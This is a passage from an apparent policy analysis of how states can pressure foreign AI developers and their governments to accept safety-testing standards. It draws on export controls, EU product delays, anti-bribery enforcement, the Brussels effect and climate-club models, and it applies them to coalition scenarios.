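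The EU has the better legal argument, since a rule can be neutral even if most of the companies it covers come from one country. But the minister's remark gives the complaint some support, because it suggests that Europe benefits from fining foreigners. An AI standard will attract the same complaint, as most frontier developers are American or Chinese. A could weaken the complaint by bringing its first case against one of its own developers, if one is in breach, and by spending fines on testing laboratories or on victims of AI incidents. These steps probably wouldn't stop Trump from threatening tariffs, but B and C would find it easier to defend A.

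### When the home state or the developer withholds the product

The most advanced models mostly come from outside the adopting states, so the home state can also cut off the supply. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (News Anyway, *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks*, 2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all its customers (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026).

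The government acted after Amazon found what officials described as a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. Two weeks later the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the order. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). Fable returned to general use, but only approved American organisations regained access to Mythos.

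The order was a security measure, but it showed that the United States could use the same power to retaliate against a foreign law. Threatening to withhold D's models would have little force if A were already excluding D. A threat to withhold every developer's models, including those that had passed A's tests, would be much stronger, because A's banks and hospitals would have few good substitutes. Carrying it out would also harm the home state's own developers, since D alone earns $1.6 billion a year in A, and customers elsewhere would start looking for suppliers that no single government could cut off.

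A can best prepare by keeping working copies of good open-weight models on computers in its own territory and practising moving important services onto them. A contract requiring D to host its model in A would not be enough, because D would still have to obey its home government. The open models may be less capable than D's best, but they would keep a hospital's systems running while the two governments negotiated.

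Developers also withhold products on their own account, and the EU has had the most experience of this.

| Product | Launch elsewhere | Launch in the EU | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | About 4 months |
| Meta's Threads | July 2023 | December 2023 | About 5 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | About 5 months |
| OpenAI's Sora video tool | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months |

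Google delayed Bard after the Irish privacy regulator complained that it had received too little information. Apple blamed its delay on the DMA's requirement that its products work with those of competitors. In all four cases the company released its product in Europe within six months, which suggests that the market was worth more to it than the cost of complying. Meta's multimodal Llama models are a partial exception, because Meta excluded European users from the licence for more than one version.

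These cases do not prove that every developer would return. The EU is a very large market, and the companies sometimes changed their products only slightly. If C acted alone in the running example, D would gain only $0.14 billion a year by staying and complying, and its managers might decide the market wasn't worth their attention. A delay is also not always a loss for A, since safety tests are partly meant to stop a developer from releasing a model before it is ready.

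### Judging the defences

Acting jointly helps most if the adopting states also share the cost of retaliation. Suppose the standard is worth $1.25 billion a year to state A, $0.75 billion to state B and $0.5 billion to state C. The home state picks one of them and threatens it with tariffs that would cost that state $2 billion.

| State | Yearly value of the standard | Cost if it bears the tariff alone | Cost if the three share it |
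|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.25bn | $2.0bn | $1.0bn |
| B | $0.75bn | $2.0bn | $0.6bn |
| C | $0.50bn | $2.0bn | $0.4bn |

Any of the three would give in if it had to pay alone. If they agree beforehand to compensate the target, and divide the cost in proportion to D's sales, each is better off keeping the standard. The agreement fails if the home state punishes all three at once, because the total cost of $6 billion exceeds the $2.5 billion that the standard is worth to them. But punishing all three would also hurt the home state's own importers and shoppers more. Supporters of the shipping framework were numerous enough to share costs in this way but had no agreement to do so.

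Applying the rule even-handedly takes little effort, and A needs to do it anyway to defend a ban under trade law. It does little to deter the home state, though. European airlines paid the emissions charge on the same routes as their American competitors, and the United States still objected. Even-handed enforcement is more useful for keeping B and C on A's side and for denying the home state an easy argument to make to its own public.

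Phasing in the rule gives D time to prepare and the home state time to organise opposition. Governments approved the shipping framework six months before the meeting that was supposed to adopt it, which gave the United States time to threaten the framework's supporters. The EU handled this better with the AI Act, which it adopted in full before most of the duties began. The duties on general-purpose models applied from August 2025 and the fines from August 2026, so opponents who wanted a delay had to persuade the EU to change an existing law. A could likewise require reports in the first year and outside tests in the second, with both dates set in the statute.

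Exempting developers whose home state has equivalent rules lets that state end the dispute without admitting defeat. The EU's airline law allowed a similar exemption for flights arriving from countries with their own measures against aviation emissions. Governments did not use it, partly because asking for an exemption would have meant accepting the EU's right to judge their laws. The adopting state can make an exemption less humiliating by recognising a test that the home state's laboratories already perform, or by letting an international body decide whether the rules are equivalent. In the side-by-side tax deal, governments granted the exemption before writing its conditions. The adopting state should decide in advance which tests it will never give up.

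The EU also has an anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023, which applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The EU can respond with tariffs, limits on services and investment, exclusion from public contracts, or restrictions on intellectual property rights. A threat to impose tariffs unless the EU dropped an AI fine would seem to qualify.

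The instrument is slow, however. The Commission may take about four months to examine a case, and member states normally have another eight weeks to decide by qualified majority whether coercion has taken place. The EU must then try to negotiate before it retaliates. The American threat produced the tax exemption in about five weeks. There is no public sign that the EU has used the instrument, and a member state whose companies sell a lot of cars or wine to the United States has reason to vote against using it.

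A, B and C could write a faster version into their treaty. The treaty could define retaliation against the standard, give a small panel 30 days to decide whether it has occurred, and list the responses that would follow unless a majority voted to stop them. The responses should target services that are easy to replace, since a tariff on chips or a ban on the home state's cloud providers would hurt A's economy more than it would worry the home state's government.

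## Judging whether a scheme will work

State A's scheme can get developer D to comply without getting D's government to adopt the standard. D will comply if the tests cost it less than the penalties. Its government also has to consider voters, other industries and its rivalry with other powers, so it may refuse for years. A would like that government to adopt the standard, because A could then stop using its backstop. The best evidence on whether penalising companies changes what their governments do comes from the enforcement of anti-bribery laws.

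### How the United States prosecuted foreign companies

In 1977 the United States became the first country to make bribing foreign officials a crime, when Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA). For the next twenty years American companies competed for contracts against rivals whose governments mostly tolerated such bribes. The US government then pushed for the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, which 34 states signed in 1997. It requires each of them to make foreign bribery a crime.

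The FCPA covers a foreign company if it lists its shares in the United States or does part of the bribery there. The law professor Brewster (2017) argues that prosecutors could use this power widely only once the Convention existed. Enforcing the law against American companies alone would have lost them contracts to foreign competitors. After 1997 prosecutors could pursue American and foreign companies alike, and point out that the foreign companies' own governments had accepted the same rule. By 2012 foreign companies, led by Siemens, accounted for nine of the ten largest settlements, according to Washington Monthly's *The International Consequences of US Anti-Bribery Law* (2012). A could not appeal to a shared rule in this way, because D's home state has not accepted the AI standard.

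Prosecutors also needed leverage over the company. The political scientist Crippa found that a suspect foreign company had a 0.33 probability of being investigated by the United States if it had no investment there, and about 0.61 if it had some. He argues that companies with investments in the United States worry about their reputation there and so are more willing to hand over evidence. These companies may differ in other ways, but the result fits what happened to the fines on Clearview and 4chan.

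### Whether the home states followed

Kaczmarek and Newman (2011), in *The Long Arm of the Law*, asked whether these prosecutions led other governments to enforce their own bribery laws. They followed the Convention's original signatories year by year from 1998 to 2008 and recorded when each first enforced its law. A country was about twenty times more likely to start enforcing if American prosecutors had pursued its companies.

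Prosecuting a foreign company may lead its home country to begin enforcement too, because the case can warn other companies there, help local prosecutors get money and staff, and give opposition politicians a scandal to campaign on. Germany and Britain seemed to fit this pattern, since each began enforcing only after American authorities had opened cases against Daimler and British Aerospace.

Acorn and Allen (2021), in *Transnational Legal Spillover?*, repeated the test for 29 countries with official OECD data up to 2018. The effect shrank each time they improved the model.

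| Test | Effect on a first home-state case | Effect on later cases |
|---|---|---|
| Kaczmarek and Newman's estimate | 21 times as likely | Not tested |
| Better data, ten more years | 4.5 times | Not tested |
| Later cases included | 2.9 times | 1.8 times, may be chance |
| Exports to corrupt countries included | 1.6 times, may be chance | 1.2 times, may be chance |

A country that exports a lot to corrupt countries has more companies paying bribes, so both American and local prosecutors have more to investigate. Germany and Britain are large exporters, so they might have begun enforcing at about the same time without American pressure. The published version, *Transnational Legal Spillover?* (*International Studies Quarterly*, 2024), also found no evidence of a lasting increase in enforcement.

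American prosecutions may still have had an effect. The sample contains only 18 first cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the final estimate runs from about half as likely to about 4.6 times as likely. The data therefore rule out a twentyfold effect, but not a smaller one that would still be useful.

Penalties abroad might have the useful effect of making D's home state prefer to run the tests and keep the fines itself. France took a similar course after the French engineering company Alstom agreed in 2014 to pay American authorities $772 million over bribery. Two years later France created an anti-corruption agency and a way to settle such cases itself, partly because its politicians disliked seeing French companies punished abroad. When Airbus settled with France, Britain and the United States in 2020, France received more than half of the €3.6 billion Airbus agreed to pay. *The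 Rise of Global FCPA Settlements* adds that such coordination makes companies more willing to report bribery, because they have less reason to fear punishment by several governments.

The bigger problem for A is that every country in both studies had already signed the Convention. The studies tested whether American pressure made governments keep a promise, but D's home state hasn't made one. Even with a treaty and two decades of American cases, eight of the original signatories had not completed a single case when Acorn and Allen wrote.

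### The American pause of 2025

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening new FCPA cases for 180 days, with individual exceptions, and to review the existing ones. *Executive Order 14209* (2025) justified this by saying that enforcement "actively harms American economic competitiveness". American companies made the same argument before 1997, and developers in states A, B and C will make it if their foreign rivals skip the tests.

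WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026) calls enforcement in the first three quarters of the year "almost non-existent". The law firm Paul Weiss reports that the department's review also ended early at least four deferred prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors hold back charges as long as the company meets set conditions. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Winter Review 2026* (2026) counts two corporate cases that the department resolved in 2025. In the larger one, a Guatemalan subsidiary of the Luxembourg company Millicom agreed to pay $118 million. Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which brings civil cases, started none in 2025 or the first half of 2026.

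If American pressure created lasting habits of enforcement elsewhere, other countries should now keep enforcing bribery laws without it. Mondaq's *Anticorruption Enforcement and the FCPA* claims that they are filling the gap, but Miller & Chevalier's winter review calls the signals mixed and finds most of the activity in countries that already had a record of enforcement. The OECD's working group on bribery is still active. In July 2026 it warned that Turkish companies might need closer anti-corruption checks, which Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for July 2026* (2026) calls an "exceptional step". Bribery cases take years, so it may not be clear before 2030 whether those habits have lasted.

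The pause does show that a system is fragile when one government does most of the enforcing. The department's June 2025 guidelines also direct prosecutors to consider whether a case safeguards fair opportunities for American companies (Miller & Chevalier (2026)). That makes a case against a foreign company look more like trade policy and weakens the claim of equal treatment, which Brewster considered important. If A, B and C each have the power and staff to enforce the AI standard, the scheme could survive a change of government in A.

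### When one market's rules spread abroad

A may not need to punish anyone if D finds it convenient to follow A's rules everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012, after the way companies around the world adopt EU rules. She gave five conditions for it:

1. The market is large enough that companies will not leave it.
2. Its regulators have the expertise and powers to enforce the rules.
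3. Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
4. The rules cover something that cannot easily move away, such as sales to consumers, who stay where they are, unlike investors' money.
5. Making one version of the product for the world is cheaper than making two.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied a modified version of these conditions to the draft AI Act. They separated a *de facto* effect, in which companies sell the EU-compliant product elsewhere too, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments copy the law. They thought both were likely for parts of the Act. They expected the *de facto* effect mainly for some "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. High-risk systems as a whole made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They also thought China was more likely than the United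 States to copy the law.

Most of the Act's duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet, so their main forecast remains untested. They correctly foresaw that lawmakers might add duties on general-purpose models. For these models the fifth condition holds only in part. One round of tests and one safety framework can serve every market, but several developers had such frameworks before the Act required them, and developers can easily vary release dates and licences by region.

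The evidence on governments is weaker. In December 2024, South Korea passed a broad AI law that resembles the EU's in some ways. California and New York require safety frameworks, as the EU does, but their legislators could have taken the idea from the developers. The US federal government opposes global rules altogether.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, predict that neither the EU nor the United States will impose its AI rules on the rest of the world, because there is "simply too much at stake" for other countries. They describe a game in which a government makes a rule and companies comply, evade it or leave. The government then decides whether to extend the rule abroad, and other governments can respond by attracting the companies with laxer rules or shutting out foreign products. The result could be separate local rules, a common standard, one power's rules everywhere,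 or a divided internet. For AI, they expect division with occasional cooperation, and think some countries might accept worse models overall to stay ahead of their rivals.

Their argument relies on incentives and historical examples, so its strength depends on how much a given rule would harm the home state. A copyright rule that deprived D of half its training data could end the home state's technical lead. A safety test that takes a few weeks probably would not, unless two countries were so close that a few weeks mattered. Their argument is also stronger for governments than for companies. A government that would never copy a European law may still let its developers follow it, much as the United States lets its ships follow the Maritime Labour Convention.

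### How a penalty changes the decision to join

If the standard does not spread by itself, A, B and C can penalise states that stay out. The economist William Nordhaus modelled this for climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and tested carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne with tariffs from zero to 10%.

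Without a tariff, no club that cut emissions by much was stable, because each region did better by staying out and benefiting from the others' cuts. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in nearly every region. At $50, the tariff had to be about 5%, and at $100, even a 10% tariff left most regions outside. Joining becomes less attractive at higher carbon prices because the cost of cutting emissions rises faster than the price, while the penalty for staying out does not rise with it.

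The same reasoning applies to an AI standard. Suppose adopting it would cost D's home state $2 billion a year and give its residents safety benefits worth $1.2 billion. The home state would lose $0.8 billion a year by joining, so it stays out. If each adopting state imposes a penalty that costs the home state $0.3 billion a year, it takes three adopters to make joining worthwhile, because their penalties total $0.9 billion. Each new member makes the next one more likely to join. A stricter standard that cost the home state $3 billion a year but gave it no extra safety would need seven adopters.

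Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and proposed changing trade law to forbid retaliation. That assumption is reasonable for a small exporter but poor for the United States or China. His tariff also falls on industries that have nothing to do with carbon, and an AI club that put a tariff on the home state's cars would have trouble defending it under trade law. The most useful lesson for A may be to start with a standard that is cheap to meet, since it needs a smaller penalty and gives the home state less reason to resist.

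### A checklist for adopting states

A government can check seven conditions before it starts, mostly from public information:

1. *The developer's profit at stake.* D complies if its expected loss exceeds the $0.5 billion cost. With D's 40% profit margin and a 0.5 chance of exclusion, the adopting states need a little over 6% of its worldwide revenue. If exclusion is 90% likely, 3.5% is enough.
2. *Who holds the chokepoint.* The adopting states should count the companies that could replace each of D's main suppliers, and note which governments those companies answer to.
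3. *Whether breaches can be seen.* An official should be able to say how A would learn of a missed test if D said nothing.
4. *Whether substitutes exist.* A's hospitals and banks can try running on another model for a week.
5. *The home state's power to retaliate.* This depends on how much the adopting states export to it, whether they rely on it for defence, and whether its government can act without passing a new law.
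6. *The number of adopting states.* Only those with a law in force and an agreement to share the cost of retaliation should count.
7. *An honourable way for the home state to comply.* There should be a test or law of its own that the adopting states could recognise.

The conditions interact, so A cannot judge a scheme by counting how many it meets. Large penalties achieve little if A cannot detect a breach. The first two conditions can substitute for each other, since a developer with no sales in A may still need a supplier that sells there. More adopters make retaliation easier to bear, and a face-saving way to comply makes retaliation less likely.

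In the table, substitutes are those available to the adopting states if they lose the foreign companies.

| Precedent | Profit at stake | Chokepoint | Breaches seen | Substitutes | Power to retaliate | Adopters | Honourable way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bribery cases | High for listed firms | US stock market | Often not | Many | Mostly low | 34 signed, few enforced | Prosecute at home | Firms paid, states' response unclear |
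| Montreal Protocol | High | None | Mostly | Growing | Mostly low | Many | Fund, exemptions | All states joined |
| FATF grey list | High in poorer states | Banks | Partly | Many | Low | Most large economies | Reform and leave list | Laws changed |
| FATCA | High | US securities | Partly | Many | Mostly low | One | Report via own government | Reports arrived |
| Pillar Two backstop | Moderate | None | Yes | Not tested | High | Dozens | Exemption | US firms exempt |
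| EU aviation charge | Low | Airports | Yes | Few | High | EU and neighbours | Equivalent measures | Long-haul flights exempt |
| Shipping emissions | Moderate | Ports | Yes | Few | High | 63 backed draft | Weaker text | Delayed |

Of the factors in the table, an opponent's power to retaliate matches the results most closely. The three schemes that faced a powerful opponent lost the disputed part or remain stuck, although breaches were easy to see in all three. The other four achieved at least some of their aims. But seven well-known cases are a small sample, and anyone who scores them already knows how they ended. The United States also opposed all three unsuccessful schemes and led or supported the other four, so the table cannot show whether another strong home state, such as China, could resist as well on its own.

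### The EU alone against American developers

The EU's market is probably large enough to make developers comply. Detailed figures on their sales there are not public, but Google, Meta, Apple and OpenAI all brought delayed products to Europe within six months. Breaches are fairly easy to detect in models on sale but very hard to detect in models that developers use only internally. European customers could switch from one American developer to another, though few could do without all of them. The EU could also offer developers a face-saving way to comply by accepting Californian filings or the results of American tests.

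Of these conditions, the EU is weakest on withstanding retaliation by the home state. The US government can threaten European carmakers with tariffs within days, while the EU's anti-coercion procedure takes months. Most likely, American developers will document and test the models they sell in Europe, and the Commission will avoid imposing very large fines. That would still be worth having, but it would leave models that developers use only internally mostly out of reach.

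The Commission's questions of 6 November to OpenAI and Anthropic are an early test. If the answers are incomplete and the Commission has neither evaluated a model nor opened a case by the summer of 2027, developers will reasonably conclude that they can ignore the harder duties.

### A coalition of middle powers

In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed a wider group. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises their commentary, countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members would require pre-release testing and independent audits for access to their combined markets. They would also share testing laboratories and incident reports, and agree on a common position before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

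In principle, this group meets more of the conditions than the EU does. Its markets are larger, and its members host chokepoint suppliers such as ASML and Samsung. The research group Forethought discusses a bargain in which middle powers keep supplying chips and the United States keeps giving them access to its best models. If members shared laboratories, the smaller ones would not each have to find their own experts.

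Several writers doubt that middle powers should try such a scheme. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that the race these countries can win is the race to use frontier AI in their governments and economies. A country that followed this advice would be reluctant to shut out the best models. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht urges safety advocates to appeal to each country's own interests instead of global governance. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes joint effort as crucial but recommends keeping it modest and avoiding confrontation with either superpower. By contrast, the Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that the task now falls to middle powers because the United States and China have declined it.

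Leicht's advice and the proposal conflict less than they seem to. A government that wants its hospitals to depend on AI has a self-interested reason to require tests. A rule that applies to new models one at a time would do these countries little harm unless every developer refused to comply at the same time. Brookings' caution is harder to answer, because a market ban is confrontational however the coalition words it.

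The weakest condition is the number of adopting states, because so far there are none outside the EU. LaForge and Orr cite more than 30 leaders who have endorsed the September call for control, but endorsing it does not oblige them to close a market. India and Japan were absent when the call appeared. Japan and South Korea have signed the American declaration on secure supply chains, so they are also unlikely to use chips against the United States. The members also want different things from Washington, so it could offer each a separate deal.

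The group would be failing if no large member outside the EU had a bill before parliament by the Geneva summit. The bill would need to set out the test and the date it starts to apply, and another joint declaration would not be a good substitute.

### A US-led group against Chinese open-weight developers

For this scenario, the US government would first have to adopt the kind of standard it now opposes. It might do so if a Chinese model caused a serious attack. The group would then have a strong chokepoint in advanced chips, and it could easily detect breaches because the weights are public. American models would be good substitutes for most customers, although they cost more.

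The weakest condition is the profit at stake. A Chinese developer that gives its model away earns little in the group's markets, and its home market would support it if the group's markets closed. In the running example, if exclusion were certain, a developer with 1% of its revenue in the group's states would lose $160 million a year, about a third of what the tests cost. The group would have to rely on chips for pressure, and that pressure weakens as Chinese chips improve.

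China can also retaliate. It refines most of the world's rare earth metals, which carmakers and weapons manufacturers need, and it restricted exports of several of them in 2025. The group also can't offer an honourable way out yet, because passing a test would not exempt a Chinese developer from the November rule on rented chips. The group could promise chips to any developer that passes, but many in Washington would object that the controls exist to slow China down.

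The ban can be judged by the first major model that a listed developer releases after it takes effect. If the developer releases the model on schedule and untested, and companies in the group's own countries keep building products on it under other names, the ban has failed to change the behavior of either the developer or its users. If the developer also trained the model on Chinese chips, the group can no longer use its control of chip supply as a chokepoint.
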